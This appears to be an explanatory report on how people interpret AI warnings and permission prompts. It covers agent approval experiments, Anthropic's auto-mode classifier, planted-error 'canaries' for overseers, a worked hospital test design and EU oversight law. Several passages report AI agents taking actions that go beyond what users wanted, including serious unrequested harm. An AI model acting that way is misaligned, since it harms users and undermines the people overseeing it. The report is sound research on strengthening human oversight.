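| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

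People given more information understood the requests better and stopped more of the dangerous ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous requests from safe ones, also rose, so they were not just rejecting more of everything. This supports the idea that people approve some dangerous actions because they don't understand them, and that a better prompt can reduce these approvals.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Adding a summary of what the action would do given the earlier steps may have reduced dangerous approvals further, but the effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of dangerous approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than without it, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a link across several steps, people approved seven of 30 dangerous requests in each version.

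Half of the requests in this experiment were dangerous, so people had a good reason to read them. In ordinary work, nearly all requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous and the fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer to judge than the shortest, people would spend almost five extra hours on 1,000 requests to raise their chance of stopping the dangerous one by 31 percentage points. That is about 15 hours for each additional dangerous action stopped. The time might be worth it to protect a company's customer database, but probably not to protect a folder that has a backup. People would probably also stop reading the longer prompts long before the thousandth request.

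A clearer display can give people unjustified confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that a column of green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since some ticks were mistaken.

### Letting software decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers they could barely inspect or control. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an automated reviewer is much better at stopping obviously dangerous commands than a person answering a long series of prompts.

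The experiment doesn't give the classifier's false-alarm rate either, but Anthropic reported one for a previous version in its earlier post. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, all of which Anthropic treats as harmless. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that for people who review every action carefully, handing decisions to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

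Data from real use also favour auto mode, but less convincingly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each group.

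Classifiers could also filter requests and leave people to decide the doubtful ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the earlier version of Anthropic's classifier would flag about five in every 1,000, and roughly one in six flagged actions would be dangerous. A person would have much more reason to read the flagged requests than to read all 1,000.

Yan's experiment included a filter of this kind, and it did not make people more watchful. A model allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% when they had to approve everything. The day had only 18 actions, so people may not have been tired enough for the filter to help. They may also need to know that software has already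 removed safe requests before they become more suspicious of the rest.

People may not catch the dangerous actions that a filter misses. Anthropic's testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer checking a single change to their own company's database has more reason to read it than a tester who has already reviewed fifty prompts that day, but nobody has yet measured how much more such engineers catch.

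## What would an adequate test of an AI system's warnings include?

Most experiments on AI signals have used people with little at stake, and few have followed them for more than a session or two. An organisation that plans to rely on these signals for important work needs better evidence. Suppose a hospital is about to introduce an assistant that summarises medical records, and first wants to know whether its doctors will respond well to the assistant's warnings. The results below are invented, but the calculations would apply to a real assistant.

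### The assistant and the correct responses

When a patient arrives, the assistant reads the record, which may run to hundreds of pages, and writes a ten-line summary of medicines, allergies, test results and so on. It then checks each line against the record and puts a yellow flag, "May not match the record", on any line it can't confirm. If it can't read a document, it abstains and writes, for example, "Kidney results not summarised: scanned pages could not be read."

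The users are the doctors who admit patients, including temporary doctors who may be seeing the assistant for the first time during a night shift. They have to decide which lines to check against the record, and then what to prescribe.

Before involving any doctors, the testers should measure how often flagged and unflagged lines are wrong. Two pharmacists compare 2,000 lines with the full records and find that 60 are wrong. The assistant flagged 45 of these, along with 97 of the 1,940 correct lines. So 45 of the 142 flagged lines are wrong (32%), compared with 15 of the 1,858 unflagged lines (0.8%).

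If a check takes a minute and always finds the error, checking a flagged line is worthwhile when an error in it would do more harm than losing about three minutes (1 / 0.317). For an unflagged line, the threshold is about two hours (1 / 0.0081). Measuring harm in minutes is crude but good enough to decide most cases. A wrong dose is worse than losing three minutes, and giving penicillin to someone with a severe penicillin allergy is far worse than losing two hours.

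| What the doctor sees | Correct response | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on a medicine, dose or allergy | Open the source document before prescribing | "The assistant has already corrected this line." |
| A flag on the patient's former occupation, which has no bearing on the prescription | Carry on | None, though "I can't use this summary" would waste time |
| "Kidney results not summarised" | Read the scanned pages or order a test | "The patient has no kidney problems." |
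| No flag on a routine line | Accept it | "Someone has checked this line." |
| No flag on the allergy line, and the doctor is about to prescribe penicillin | Check anyway | "It would have a flag if it were wrong." |

The table includes cases in which the right response is to do nothing, so a doctor who checks everything will not get full marks. Several clinicians should judge every case independently before the test begins. Reviewers of hospital alerts in Seoul often disagreed about what a colleague should have done, so testers should drop any case that similarly divides the clinicians.

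### How many people a comprehension test needs

In the comprehension test, doctors look at a summary and explain each signal as if handing over the patient to a colleague. They then answer questions about invented patients with the summary still in view, as in the studies of drug labels. Two people mark the answers separately. The hospital decides in advance that a signal passes only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers is at least 85% and the upper limit for dangerous misreadings is at most 1%.

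Suppose 90% of a sample of 139 doctors explain the flag correctly. The usual approximation for the lower end of the interval is

p − 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 139) ≈ 0.85

This apparent pass relies on an approximation that sets the lower end slightly too high when a score is close to 100%. The more accurate Wilson interval gives a lower end of about 84%. By that formula, a score of 90% needs at least about 196 people to pass.

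Even 196 doctors are too few to plan on. If exactly 90% of all doctors understand the flag, about half of all samples will score below 90% by chance, and the hospital will reject a good flag. To give a good flag an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs to test about 360 doctors.

Dangerous misreadings need a different calculation because testers hope to find none. If 1% of doctors misread the flag dangerously, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them. Testers who find none among 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When there are no dangerous misreadings, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of doctors tested. One dangerous misreading among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 doctors to allow one and keep the limit at about 1%.

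An average can also hide a group that does badly. Suppose the 360 doctors include 300 permanent staff, of whom 285 (95%) understand the flag, and 60 temporary doctors, of whom 39 (65%) do. The overall score is 90% and the flag passes, although about a third of the temporary doctors don't know what it means. Testing only a few of them would not help much, because if 18 out of 20 answered correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

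The precision of a result depends mainly on how many people are tested, and much less on their share of the workforce. Testing temporary doctors separately therefore takes about as many participants as testing the whole staff. One hospital may not employ 360 temporary doctors, which is a good reason for the developer to run the test once across many hospitals. The groups worth testing separately are those with a specific reason to misunderstand the warnings, which might include doctors who are new to the assistant, doctors working in a second language, and anyone who can't easily see yellow on white.

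### Testing what doctors do

In the behavioural test, each doctor prescribes for 40 fictional patients in two 90-minute sessions. The patients' summaries contain 400 lines in total. At the rates the pharmacists found, 12 lines are wrong. Nine of those have flags and three don't, and 19 correct lines also have flags. The testers keep to these rates, though adding more errors would give them more data.

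According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The test should therefore include obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high, and subtle ones, such as a medicine the patient stopped taking last month. The unflagged errors should come from the 15 real ones that the assistant failed to flag, because invented ones might be easier to spot. Each error should appear early for some doctors and late for others, so that the testers can separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of the error's difficulty.

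The testers randomly assign doctors to three groups. One sees the summaries with their signals, another sees the same summaries without the signals, and a third has only the original records. The hospital needs the third group to find out whether doctors prescribe more safely without the assistant, even if the signals improve it. For all three groups, the testers count harmful prescriptions and measure the time taken.

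The table shows a possible result for the two groups with summaries, measured as the average number of errors per doctor that affect a prescription.

| | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Nine errors that the assistant flags | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Three errors that it doesn't flag | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Total | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The signals prevent 3.6 errors per doctor on flagged lines but add 0.3 on unflagged ones, presumably because doctors trust a line more when other lines have flags. On balance the signals are clearly worth having, but this depends on how many errors the assistant flags. If it flagged only three of the 12 errors and doctors behaved in the same way, the signals would prevent 1.2 errors and add 0.9, so the net benefit would fall from 3.3 errors per doctor to 0.3. A test with only flagged errors could not reveal this because it would miss the errors that the signals add on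 unflagged lines.

The small increase on unflagged lines is also the hardest result to establish. Doctors miss 60% of the errors on these lines without signals and 70% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group must face about 356 unflagged errors, which means 119 doctors with three errors each. One doctor's three results will tend to be similar, so they provide less information than results from three doctors. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the number rises 20%, to 143 doctors per group. Three groups would need 429 doctors for three hours each.

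After the second session, the testers show each doctor a few flags that the doctor responded to wrongly and ask whether they noticed the flag, what they thought it meant and why they carried on. Asking earlier would reveal what the test is about. The answers, together with a log of the documents each doctor opened, help the testers distinguish doctors who missed the flag from those who misunderstood it and those who understood it but judged the check unnecessary. The testers can also link comprehension to behaviour in the same people, which the Chrome researchers could not do.

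### Following the doctors for eight weeks

Doctors may respond to flags differently after seeing hundreds of them. The hospital therefore introduces the signals one ward at a time, in random order, and uses the wards still waiting as a comparison. After eight weeks, it repeats the comprehension questions and checks how often doctors opened the source document for flagged lines.

If that rate has fallen, doctors may just have learned which flags they can safely ignore. To find out, pharmacists must check real lines against the record and see whether any errors affected prescriptions. Finding 100 flagged errors would take about 316 checks, but finding 100 unflagged ones would take about 12,400, or more than 200 hours at a minute each. Because this takes so long, it is tempting to plant errors instead.

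### Planted errors in airports

For decades, airports have tested screeners with X-ray software that occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener immediately learns whether the item was planted, then inspects the bag again without the inserted image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software had inserted an item into 2.9% of bags. To find out how many events it takes to measure one screener's ability, they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects skill rather than luck. About 100 events gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average screener caught less than 90% of the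 items. When nearly all screeners catch almost every item, their scores are too similar to separate good screeners from poor ones.

In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores on planted images were more likely to catch the real items. This evidence is important because screeners in an earlier study had considered about a third of such images unrealistic. But the software measured only detection, not false alarms, so a screener could have raised their score by reporting more bags.

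A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups or for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory training. They found that reliability grows with the number of events as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is that of a test k times as long,

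r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore takes about 171 events in total, and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. A screener at this airport met roughly 400 a year. If the hospital planted two errors a week for each doctor, 100 would take almost a year and 386 nearly four, assuming that doctors differ in skill about as much as screeners do. The assistant would have changed many times by then. But fifty doctors would together produce 100 results in a week, so the hospital could quickly see whether its staff as a whole were catching fewer errors than before.

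### Planted errors for people who oversee agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill people need to oversee AI agents. Among other remedies, they suggest using the same method by planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. An organisation could give overseers who miss a canary a break, other work or retraining. Unlike a questionnaire, a canary doesn't rely on overseers to notice that their own judgement is slipping.

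The proposal comes from a position paper that reports no experiment. Mitchell and colleagues call missed canaries (planted errors) direct evidence of degraded judgement, but alert people miss some errors too. An overseer who catches 80% of planted errors on average has a 67% chance of missing at least one of the next five (1 − 0.8⁵). Offering a break after one miss does little harm if the overseer was fine, but compulsory retraining after one miss would mostly punish people for bad luck.

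Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for performance reviews. They mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to improve their score. Doctors whose pay depended on catching planted errors might learn to recognise the planted ones. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, according to Buser and colleagues.

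A planted error in a real patient's summary could affect the treatment, a danger that airports mostly avoid. The hospital could instead plant errors in the summaries of fictional patients, much as some airports insert images of entire bags that belong to no passenger. This works for a pharmacist who reviews prescriptions remotely, but not for a doctor who is about to walk to the patient's bed. For that doctor, the software would have to reveal the error before releasing the prescription. The hospital should never plant errors in emergencies. It should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when, and keep individual scores from their managers. If it can't guarantee that every planted error will be removed in time, it should pay for the pharmacists' 200 hours.

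### Planting changes what it measures

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted items counteract it. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. They pointed out the T in each extra display after the student responded. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms.

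Later experiments suggest that the extra targets helped because they made targets seem more common, not just because students got feedback. The benefit was greatest when the planted letter was the one students were looking for. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading a medical record, but radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

If the same holds for the hospital, planted errors will make its doctors more watchful while the planting continues. A temporary trial would then overstate how well they perform without planted errors. If the hospital planted errors permanently, the results would reflect its doctors' normal working conditions. It would also need to plant many kinds of error, because doctors who saw only planted allergy errors might get better at spotting those and no better at noticing a missing kidney result.

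The low-prevalence effect is also why the behavioural test should use the real error rate. A tester who made half of the lines wrong would need far fewer doctors, but would be measuring their behaviour at a much higher error rate than they face in practice.

### Other reasons the results could be wrong

Doctors who know they are in a test will probably read more carefully. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall, although they still missed more when targets were rare. Testers can't ethically hide the behavioural test from doctors, but they can avoid saying that it is about flags. They can also compare its results with the pharmacists' audit of real work. If doctors caught 80% of flagged errors in the test and 50% on the wards, the hospital should plan for 50%.

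Feedback is harder to get right. On a ward, doctors can find out whether a flag was justified by opening the source document, but they may never hear about an unflagged error they accepted. They therefore learn about false alarms from experience, but very little about misses. If testers marked every answer, they would give participants training that doctors never get on the ward. If they gave no feedback, participants could not learn which flags to ignore. The best compromise is to let participants open the fictional records and find out whatever a real record would reveal.

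A new version of the assistant can make all these results obsolete. Suppose an update reduces wrong lines from 3% to 0.5%, with the same hit and false-alarm rates. The warnings will look the same, but only about 7% of flagged lines will be wrong, so doctors who learned that a third of flagged lines are wrong will check too often.

The hospital could not repeat the whole test after each update, but it could repeat the pharmacists' comparison of 2,000 lines for every version, because that takes only a few days and needs no doctors. It would repeat the comprehension test when the wording or meaning of a signal changed, and the behavioural test when the flag's hit rate or positive predictive value moved outside a range agreed in advance. After a large improvement, 2,000 lines may be too few, since at an error rate of 0.5% they would contain only about ten errors.

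### Could simulated doctors take the test?

A developer could have a language model play the doctors at almost no cost and rerun the test overnight. But in the best available comparison with real people, the 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, the patients GPT-4o simulated were a poor guide to where real people went wrong.

Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o does, but there is no obvious reason a model would reproduce the behavior that the hospital's test depends on, such as skipping a line at the end of a night shift or growing used to a yellow flag over eight weeks. A developer could prompt the model to miss a fifth of the flags, but would then be choosing the result instead of measuring it.

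Simulated doctors are still useful for rehearsing the test. They can reveal that a fictional record contradicts itself, that a question gives away its answer, or that the log fails to record a click. Before using them for more than rehearsal, a developer should give simulated and real doctors the same 40 patients and see whether they miss the same errors. Similar average scores would not be enough, because the developer needs to know which signals to fix. Even if the two groups miss the same errors with one version of the assistant, they might not with the next.

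### What European law requires

Some duties in the European Union's AI Act seem to require a test like this. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products. Whether the records assistant would count as high-risk depends on its intended use.

*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires developers to supply instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital rather than the doctor on the night shift. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it, and the measures for human oversight. The pharmacists' figures would fit well in these instructions.

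The duties in the European Commission's *Article 14* relate more closely to the doctor. Developers must provide the system so that overseers "are enabled" to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

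None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The later date is likelier for an assistant that counts as part of a medical device.

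None of the three articles explicitly requires anyone to test whether overseers understand a system's signals. A regulator could argue that a developer can't show that people are "enabled" to interpret a flag without asking some of them what it means. But the developer could reply that it supplied a manual and a training video, and the articles don't settle who is right. The FDA leaves much less room for this argument when it asks drug manufacturers for a comprehension study.

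*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors might check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor using a checklist would confirm, for example, that overseers have received training and that a stop button exists. An auditor running an empirical test would observe whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues note that checklists are cheap but may lead auditors to approve oversight that doesn't work, while empirical tests require expertise and money that small companies may lack. They also say it is unclear how often to repeat a test after an update.

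A checklist can fail to test whether people understand an AI system's outputs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions for AI in recruitment, including one about how overseers are trained to interpret outputs correctly. A company can answer that question in full by describing a course, even if everyone who took the course misreads the outputs.

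Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubt. The hospital's test could be divided this way. Most developers can afford a comprehension study with 360 people, particularly if one study serves every customer. The behavioural test with 429 doctors is too expensive for most of them, so regulators could reserve it for systems whose errors can kill.

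Standards could eventually make the duties more concrete. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the only such standard under the AI Act covered quality management. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on human oversight listed by Germany's standards body, DIN, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". This clause comes closer than anything else in these documents to requiring evidence about overseers. However, automation bias is over-reliance, and a doctor can avoid it by distrusting everything, without understanding any of the flags. The draft is open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, so the final wording may differ.

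### Laws that require chatbot reminders

Lawmakers have been more specific about a simpler message, that the user is talking to an AI. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers since 2 August 2026 to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. New York's 2025 law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a relationship, requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires a reminder every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors, that the chatbot is not human and that they should consider taking a break.

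These laws specify the content of a message and, in the two American states, how often it must appear. They don't set a target for how many users should understand it. Their main message, that a companion is software, also differs from a warning about errors, because a teenager can know this and still believe everything the companion writes about medicines.

The three-hour interval between reminders would be easy to study. An operator could randomly vary it between one hour and six, ask users afterwards what the reminder said, and record whether they took a break. Hourly reminders might lead to more breaks, or users might learn to close them faster.
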